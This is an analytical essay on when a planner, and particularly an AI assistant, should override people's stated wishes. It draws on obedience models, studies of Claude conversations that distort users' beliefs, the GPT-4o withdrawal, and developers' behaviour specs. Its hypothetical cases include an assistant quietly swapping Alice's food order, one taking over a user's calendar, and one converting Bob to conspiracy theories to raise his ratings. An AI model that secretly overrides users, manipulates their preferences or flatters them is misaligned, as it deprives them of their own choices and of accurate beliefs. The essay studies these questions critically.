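Suppose a planner and a recipient each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what would be best for the recipient. The planner is right 90% of the time and the recipient 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 720 questions and both are wrong on 20, so they disagree on 260. The planner is right on 180 of these and the recipient on 80. The planner is right in only about 69% of their disagreements because the recipient also gets right most of the questions that the planner gets right.

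In general, if the planner is right with probability *p* and the recipient with probability *r*:

odds that the planner is right, given a disagreement = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*r* / (1 − *r*)]

For the 90% planner, the odds are 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to 1. So if a wrongful override does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a rightful one does good, the planner should defer every time.

| Planner's accuracy (recipient's is 80%) | Planner right when they disagree | Overriding breaks even if a wrongful override costs |
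|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 0.58 times the gain from a rightful one |
| 80% | 50% | 1 times the gain |
| 90% | 69% | 2.25 times the gain |
| 99% | 96% | 24.75 times the gain |

A planner that is right 99% of the time could justify overriding people even where mistakes are very harmful, but it has to know its own accuracy. Suppose a wrongful override does 20 times as much harm as a rightful one does good. A planner that believes it is right 99% of the time will go ahead, but if it is actually right 90% of the time, it will do more harm than good on average.

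People may also resent being overruled even when the planner is right. Suppose that, before counting this resentment, the recipient gains one unit from a rightful override and loses one unit from a wrongful one. The recipient then gains an average of 0.38 units per override by the 90% planner. If the recipient loses 0.4 units to resentment either way, the planner should leave them alone.

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient, but it does not favour the planner. If the planner and the recipient tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same misleading leaflet, they disagree less often and the planner is right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. If both are wrong on 50 of the 1,000 questions instead of 20, the share it gets right rises to 75%.

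A more serious problem is that accuracy about facts may not carry over to values. Suppose half of the questions are about facts, such as whether a treatment works, and half are about values, such as whether its side effects are worth bearing. The planner is right on 99% of the factual questions and 81% of the value questions, while the recipient is right on 65% and 95%. Their overall averages are still 90% and 80%. But when they disagree, the planner is right 98% of the time about facts and only 18% of the time about values. A planner that knew only the two averages would expect to be right in 69% of all disagreements. This is close to the true figure of 67%, so its overall record would give it little reason to suspect a problem with its judgment about values.

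Explaining the facts first would again change the odds that the planner is right. In this example, the planner and recipient disagree on 287 questions, and in about 173 of these the recipient has a fact wrong that the planner has right. If an explanation settled 90% of those, the planner would be right in only about 29% of the remaining disagreements. If people still refuse after a good explanation, their refusal is therefore much stronger evidence against the planner than their first refusal was. An agency that then overrules them is doing so in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

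The numbers in the table are invented, and some value questions may have no right answer. Nobody has measured how often real planners and recipients are right about what would be best for the recipient. The surrogate studies measure something narrower, and their results give planners little reason to assume they are near the bottom of the table.

### When a robot should obey

The calculation treats the planner's accuracy as fixed, but a planner can also learn about people from what they ask for. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal account of when a machine that learns this way should follow orders.

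In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. Each action has features, such as how long it takes, and the person gives each feature a certain weight. The value of an action is the weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights and the robot doesn't. The person also makes mistakes, but is more likely to order better actions:

P(order *a*) ∝ exp(value of *a* / *β*)

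The person nearly always gives the best order when *β* is close to zero, and gives almost random orders when it is very large. The robot estimates the weights from past orders and takes the action that is best according to its estimate. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the average extra value it achieves compared with obeying.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that an ideal robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person never makes a mistake. As it learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best option. A robot can do better than the person's orders only by sometimes disobeying them. Someone who makes more mistakes has more to gain from such a robot in the end, but their orders also reveal less about what they want, so the robot takes longer to become useful.

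All this depends on the robot's model including everything the person cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually did as well as possible.

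The river town shows why missing features are harmful. If a robot's model of the mother includes only her family's health and the cost of water, no weighting of the two can explain why she tells it to leave the free filter alone. The robot therefore treats her order as a mistake and fills the filter. If the model also included taste and her time in the evening, her order could make sense, and the robot could learn from it. A planner with too simple a picture of people will tend to see their reasons as errors, as the planners in Lesotho did when herders kept their cattle.

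Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect this. It obeys its first several orders, ten in their simulation, and calculates for each one whether it would have obeyed had that been the first order it received. With one way of estimating the weights, a robot whose model is right should obey nearly all first orders. If it would have disobeyed many of them, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulation, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

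Before overruling anyone, an aid agency could similarly list the requests that its account of the town can't explain, and treat a long list as a sign that the account is wrong.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until their models are better. Their analysis favors the robot in some ways, since it assumes that people know what they want, that their wants don't change, and that their mistakes are random. If a woman consistently underestimated the danger of the river, the robot would infer that she cares little about illness. The robot also incurs no penalty for overruling someone who minds being overruled, unless its designers include that among the features people care about.

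## What changes when the planner is an AI system

More than a billion people use AI systems directly each month, according to *Positive Alignment*, and a few companies decide how most of those systems behave. A company whose assistant acted on its own understanding of each user would plan for far more people than Nyerere moved into villages.

Planners in earlier schemes lacked local knowledge, projected their own values onto recipients, or received uninformative feedback. Many also had power that nobody could check, or gave people no way to leave. A more capable planner would know more, but several of these failures had little to do with what the planner knew.

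### Asking everyone

The researchers in the Philippines spent two years on soil fertility after their questionnaire missed the farmers' main problem, which was a weed. An AI system could hold an open-ended conversation with every farmer in the province, in the farmer's own language, and repeat it each season. No ministry could afford to do that with human interviewers. Hayek's difficulty also shrinks, because an assistant on a mother's phone could learn the same evening that her child is ill and she has less time.

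The assistant still learns only what people tell it. A farmer who judges by touch when the soil is ready may be unable to explain how, and a user describing a quarrel gives one side of it. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and found that when the AI risked distorting a user's picture of reality, the subject was most often what a third person thought or felt. The AI had usually heard nothing from that person, yet it sometimes offered verdicts such as "he is clearly a narcissist".

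People asked how an AI should behave may also have no settled answer. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia chose between AI systems that differed on eleven ethical principles. On average they cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, but priorities varied by country and by whether the system was for medicine, finance or education. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference about any principle except responsibility. The researchers take this as a reason for regulators to set rules.

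### Correct facts and wrong goals

Greater capability helps much less with projected values, for a reason Yudkowsky gives and Carlsmith discusses. A planner who wrongly believes the river is clean will correct that belief after predicting healthy children and seeing sick ones. But a planner who puts health above everything else may predict events perfectly, and so never meet a surprise that reveals how much the mother values her evenings.

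A small error about values can also do more damage as the planner grows more powerful. Two goals may lead to the same actions in ordinary life but different ones in extreme cases, which a powerful planner is better able to bring about. Suppose an assistant cares slightly more about its user's sleep than she does. At first it suggests an earlier bedtime, and she agrees. Once it controls her calendar, it starts declining dinner invitations. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, since its defenders would need to show when and why the two goals lead to different actions. But he points out that it applies to differences in values between people as well as between people and machines.

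Yudkowsky's proposal requires people's values to converge to some extent after reflection. They may, but Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If it is false, a single AI that idealizes everyone's preferences would still have to choose between those that conflict.

Using one model for everyone makes any bias harder to notice and more harmful. When a village head has a bad idea about farming, the next village may do something else, and people can compare the harvests. A model that leans slightly towards one view of marriage or money may lean the same way in millions of conversations on the same day. The trustee models that Fulay and colleagues tested had this kind of bias, towards their own default positions. Talking to each person separately would not have cancelled it out, because every conversation would have used the same model.

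*Positive Alignment* recommends having many centres of oversight and letting people choose between a system that simply follows instructions and one that supports their long-term development. This would help if the systems differed, but two assistants with different names and the same underlying model could share most of their mistakes.

### Fast feedback on the wrong thing

Tanzanian officials measured progress by counting villages while harvests fell, and the government learned of the damage from its food imports. An AI company can collect a thumbs up or thumbs down seconds after an answer. These ratings are much better feedback on whether people liked the answer, but they may be weak evidence of whether it was good for them.

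Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could mislead them or replace their own judgment. To find out how common such conversations are, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model classified them, and the researchers checked its classifications against human labels.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with a hundred million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common where the right answer depends most on what the user values. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

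Users usually looked for confirmation of what they believed, received it from the AI and built on it. The AI seldom invented a falsehood and pressed it on an unwilling user. Some users came to believe that family members or government agencies were conspiring against them. Most of those who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret, so a planner who relied on complaints would not have learned of their cases.

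This evidence counts against a simple form of deference, in which a company trains its AI to produce whatever users rate highly. Companies often train assistants with a *preference model*, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgment about as often as answers picked at random. The model therefore did not reduce the problem, though raw user ratings might have made it much worse.

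The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the ratings. People may truly want to hand over some decisions. Patients defer to doctors, and someone who relies on satellite navigation has lost a skill but still chooses where to go. Sharma and colleagues count reliance as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, judgments that are not the person's own, or actions that conflict with their values. It is also unclear from their data how the same users would have rated a different answer. A person who asked whether to leave a partner and received a firm yes might have been even happier with an hour of good questions.

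### Changing the preferences it reads

An AI assistant that talks to someone every day may change what that person wants, and then treat the new preferences as its instructions. A health agency that surveys a town about its drinking water, by contrast, mostly leaves the residents' preferences unchanged.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person at each moment by a "cognitive state", written *θ*, which includes everything that affects how they judge what the AI does. Their judgment of an action is a number, *R*_θ(action). Most earlier models used the same *R* throughout, but here the AI's action can change *θ*, so the person may later judge the same action differently.

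In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the AI runs for ten days. The total score depends on whether it is calculated from Bob's original ratings or from those he gives as a conspiracy theorist.

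| Whose judgment counts | AI does nothing for ten days | AI shows conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each day | 0 | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | 10 × −100 = −1,000 |

An AI that maximizes Bob's satisfaction each day will convert him. Over *T* days it scores 100 × (*T* − 2), so conversion is worthwhile from the third day. An objective that counts his later satisfaction is enough to produce this result, even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time have roughly this objective. They compare the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, to the second row, where even a single day makes converting Bob worthwhile.

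Judging everything by Bob's original preferences seems to solve the problem only because he wasn't a conspiracy theorist when he signed up. If he had been, the AI would follow the same rule by keeping him one, and by drawing him back if he began to doubt. It would work against anyone who wanted to outgrow a view they held when they signed up.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. They place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition among those that choose one set of preferences and judge everything by it. Someone still has to choose that set. Even if they choose well, the AI may change the person in a way that makes them miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate being one. An AI acting on that ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

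The most cautious objective permits the AI to act only if every version of the person that could come about would think the result at least as good as having no AI:

EU_θ(AI's plan) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable *θ*

Here EU_θ is the expected total as judged by the person in state *θ*. This test protects the original Bob, but only doing nothing passes it, so the AI is useless to him. All eight objectives either encourage influence people may not want or forbid so much that the AI can hardly help.

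Planning over a shorter period doesn't remove the problem. An AI that plans only for the next moment isn't rewarded for persuading someone over a week, but it is rewarded for offering clickbait, which attracts a click now and destroys trust later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid this, but longer periods also reward slow persuasion.

The scores also don't show which influence is good. The table would be the same if the example used piano practice, which a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories. Most people would object to what happened to Bob and approve of the piano lessons, because they are judging how the change came about and whether the new preference is worth having, neither of which is in the scores.

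Perrier (2026) holds in *Post-AGI Economies* that satisfying a preference someone else induced does not count the same toward a person's welfare as satisfying one they formed themselves. On that view, a planner could discount the converted Bob's approval, much as one should discount the approval of patients whose hospital taught them to give it. But parents, friends and teachers also induce preferences, so the planner would need a way to separate manipulation from education. An AI company would have an interest in where that line was drawn.

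These are toy examples, and they assume that the AI knows exactly how each action will change a person. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because even a planner who fully knows a person's earlier and later preferences must still choose between them.

### Who can stop it, and who can leave

Ordinary chatbot users can easily leave by closing a window, a freedom Tanzanian villagers lacked. Leaving is harder for someone whose assistant holds years of memories, or who has come to believe that everyone except the assistant is lying. And the freedom to close a window doesn't help people who never chose the system, such as applicants whose benefits office uses it to decide who needs help.

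AI companies have made some promises about their power. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) describes a new section on human oversight in the October 2026 version. It says that models should stay open to correction, make mistakes and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. OpenAI also said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it did not want control of AI concentrated in a few hands. The Spec commits OpenAI to optimizing answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

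A model that obeys correction is safer than one that resists it, but users still have no control over the company that corrects it. Similarly, Tanzanian officials answered to Nyerere, but the farmers could not correct him. A user who suspected that a company had made its assistant more flattering to keep subscribers would have to rely on journalists, regulators, courts or a competitor.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

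In August 2025, OpenAI's users tested how much power they had. On 7 August the company released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people had used for more than a year. By the company's measurements, GPT-5 was an improvement. It made fewer factual errors, and in tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering answers fell from 14.5% to less than 6%.

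Many users were furious when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Some had built their work around the model, others missed its warmth, and a few wrote about it as they would about a dead friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake.

This case gives some support to all four readings of a refusal. The planner, OpenAI, was partly wrong about the facts, because the component that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer broke down at launch, which Altman admitted made the new model seem much less capable. OpenAI also missed things people valued. It later said that subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

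There was also reason to think some users were mistaken. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. Users in a small trial had liked the update, and the company traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Families later sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. The model could have partly caused users' fondness for it, as with Bob's taste for conspiracy theories. But a novelist who preferred its prose wasn't necessarily mistaken.

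Finally, people objected that OpenAI had decided without warning them or giving them a choice. They made the same complaint in September 2025, when OpenAI began sending some emotional or sensitive messages to a different model, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. ChatGPT would say which model was answering if the user asked. OpenAI had a serious reason to want more careful answers for people in distress, but the users who noticed the switch had not agreed to it.

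In January 2026 OpenAI announced, this time with two weeks' notice, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said that newer models now had the qualities people liked in GPT-4o and let users adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. Some users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts free users as not choosing GPT-4o, when they could no longer select it. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.1% could also be hundreds of thousands of people. Still, most subscribers who could have kept GPT-4o seem to have switched voluntarily, which is better evidence for the newer models than the company had in August.

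The subscribers won six more months of GPT-4o because they could complain in public and cancel their payments, but they never gained a vote, so the episode ranks as consultation at best on Arnstein's ladder. OpenAI could have learned more by keeping both models and letting people use each for a month without knowing which was which. If people preferred the new model, attachment to the GPT-4o name would explain some of the protest, but if they still chose GPT-4o, the company would have had to ask what its tests were missing.

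### What the developers instruct

In its October 2026 revision, OpenAI grouped the Model Spec's guidance under five values. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The foundation is faithfulness, which the company defines as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Within OpenAI's limits, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of it.

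That wording is close to the view that a preference is evidence of a person's values, not the final target. It gives instructions great weight but allows that something else could outweigh them. The section on context describes how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what someone wants. A separate value, human agency, limits what the model may do with that understanding. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". By this test, an assistant is paternalistic if it leads a user to a better decision in a way that makes them less able to decide for themselves later.

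Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should do this without being paternalistic or lecturing people who have not asked for moral advice. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". A person who asks for working code may be content never to learn programming, but Claude should help differently if they have said they want to learn. For legal activities that endanger only the person asking, Claude should "generally err on the side of their autonomy". The constitution also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

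The test for reliance uses an idealized preference, while the rule about danger defers to an expressed one. This combination makes sense if the reliance test mainly guides how Claude helps and the danger rule limits when it may refuse. But to apply the reliance test, a model has to predict what a person would endorse on reflection. Reflection may lead the same person to different conclusions, as Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, has argued. The disclosure test would have caught a system that was secretly converting Bob to the conspiracy theories, but not one that sincerely believed them and told him so.

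Neither document shows how models behave. According to KIberblick, OpenAI says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, and complained that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once. Such examples don't establish what a model should do when respect for a user's choice conflicts with concern for the user's welfare.

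### When a user's instruction conflicts with the AI's picture of her

Carroll and colleagues describe such a case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If the assistant predicts that she will regret the meal by morning, it could respond in at least five ways.

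| Response | Acting on idealized preferences | Deferring to what she says | Deciding together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain: remind her of the rule and her reasons for it | Yes, if it would help her see what she would want with a clear head | Once, briefly | Yes, and listen to what has changed |
| Ask: does she want to be held to the rule tonight? | Useful evidence, but her answer may not settle the matter | Yes, because she has given two conflicting instructions | Yes, and ideally she would have answered when she made the rule |
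| Offer a reversible trial: order tonight, and restore the rule tomorrow unless she cancels it | Yes, if one meal does little harm | Only if she accepts the offer | Yes, with a date to review the rule |
| Decline: refuse to order, but leave her free to order it herself | Yes, if the prediction is reliable enough | Only if she still wants the rule enforced | Yes, if that is what they agreed |
| Override: order a salad instead, or block the delivery app | Possibly, if the stakes are high and the prediction is very reliable | No | Only under a rule that she made and can cancel |

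Deferring to Alice doesn't give one obvious answer, because she gave both instructions. A planner who respects her authority would normally follow the latest one, as long as she is competent and nobody has pressured her. The exception would be a rule she made specifically to bind herself, like the directive a woman with bipolar disorder writes while she is well. But hunger doesn't impair judgment the way mania does, and Alice may have decided that one evening doesn't matter. The assistant would not have to guess if she had said at the start whether she could cancel the rule immediately or only after a night's sleep.

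Supporters of idealized preferences need not favour overriding a woman who chooses a burger over salad. Her ideal adviser might think the burger trivial, or think it important that she learn to manage her own diet. If a human friend had argued for salad, Yudkowsky would have told the friend to accept her decision. The argument for letting an AI override it depends on the AI being much better than a friend at predicting her, and nobody has yet tested that properly.

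The difference between declining and overriding is larger than it appears in the table. If the assistant declines, Alice knows it has refused and can order dinner herself in two minutes. If it quietly replaces the burger with a salad, she may blame the restaurant and never learn that the assistant disagreed with her. Secret overrides also deprive the assistant of the evidence it needs to correct its picture of her, since she can't object to what she doesn't know about.

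Explaining is also a way of influencing her. A system that could identify which memory of her father's heart attack would change her mind could win every argument, even when it was wrong. It could instead state the relevant facts once, say that it expects her to regret the order, and leave out anything meant only to sway her. If she still wants the burger after a fair explanation, the system has reason to be less confident in its prediction.

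A trial works well for dinner because Alice will still be able to judge the result tomorrow. It would be a bad way to settle whether Bob should see conspiracy theories, because seeing them would change how he judges the result. Before starting a trial, a user could write down what would count as success, and a friend could later compare the result with that note.

The developers' rules would probably let Alice have her burger. Fast food is legal and the risk is mainly to her, so under Anthropic's constitution the model should lean towards respecting her autonomy. Under OpenAI's Spec, her instruction is the clearest signal of what she values, although the model should also consider her earlier request. When a user is in acute crisis, however, Sharma and colleagues think immediate safety should come before concerns about empowerment.

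### Does the history of development apply to AI at all?

Someone could accept the evidence on planned villages and clean stoves and still doubt that it applies to AI. Nyerere's officials imposed one plan on millions of people because they could not make a separate plan for each person. An AI can do that and revise each plan every hour. It also has no career to protect by exaggerating its results, and a chatbot cannot send soldiers to enforce its plans. On this view, past schemes failed because bureaucracies had to treat people in bulk, a limitation that an AI planner does not share.

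The objection is right that failure rates from twentieth-century governments can't be applied to AI. It is also persuasive about local knowledge, which personal plans would use far better than a central plan. But French doctors kept injecting atoxyl after learning it could blind people, and Indian officials continued a sterilization drive they knew was coercive. Personal plans would not have stopped either, because the planners already knew about the harm and the people affected had no power to make them act on that knowledge.

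Carlsmith gives another reason to consult history, which is that debates about AI rely heavily on abstract arguments about ideal agents. He lists high modernism among the things that went wrong when people trusted abstractions over messier, more concrete facts. The historical record at least contains real planners, real incentives and recipients who could object. His point is about conflicts between people's values in general, not development aid, so it supports consulting the record but doesn't settle how much weight to give it.

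The record of past schemes may even lead us to underestimate the risk from AI. No government could tailor its persuasion to each citizen in a private conversation every evening, as an AI system might. Tanzania's schools shaped political attitudes for decades using the same lessons for everyone, and a system that adapted its lessons to each pupil might shape them more effectively.

Developers could test the objection by randomly dividing consenting users into two groups. One group could see the assistant's profile of them, correct it, and switch off unrequested help. The other would use a system that acted on the same kind of profile without those controls. A year later, independent researchers could compare how both groups were doing by standards the users had written down at the start. If the group without controls did just as well and minded its treatment no more than the other group did,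 tailoring plans to individuals would have removed much of what went wrong in earlier schemes. If it did worse, better predictions would not have been enough to fix those problems.
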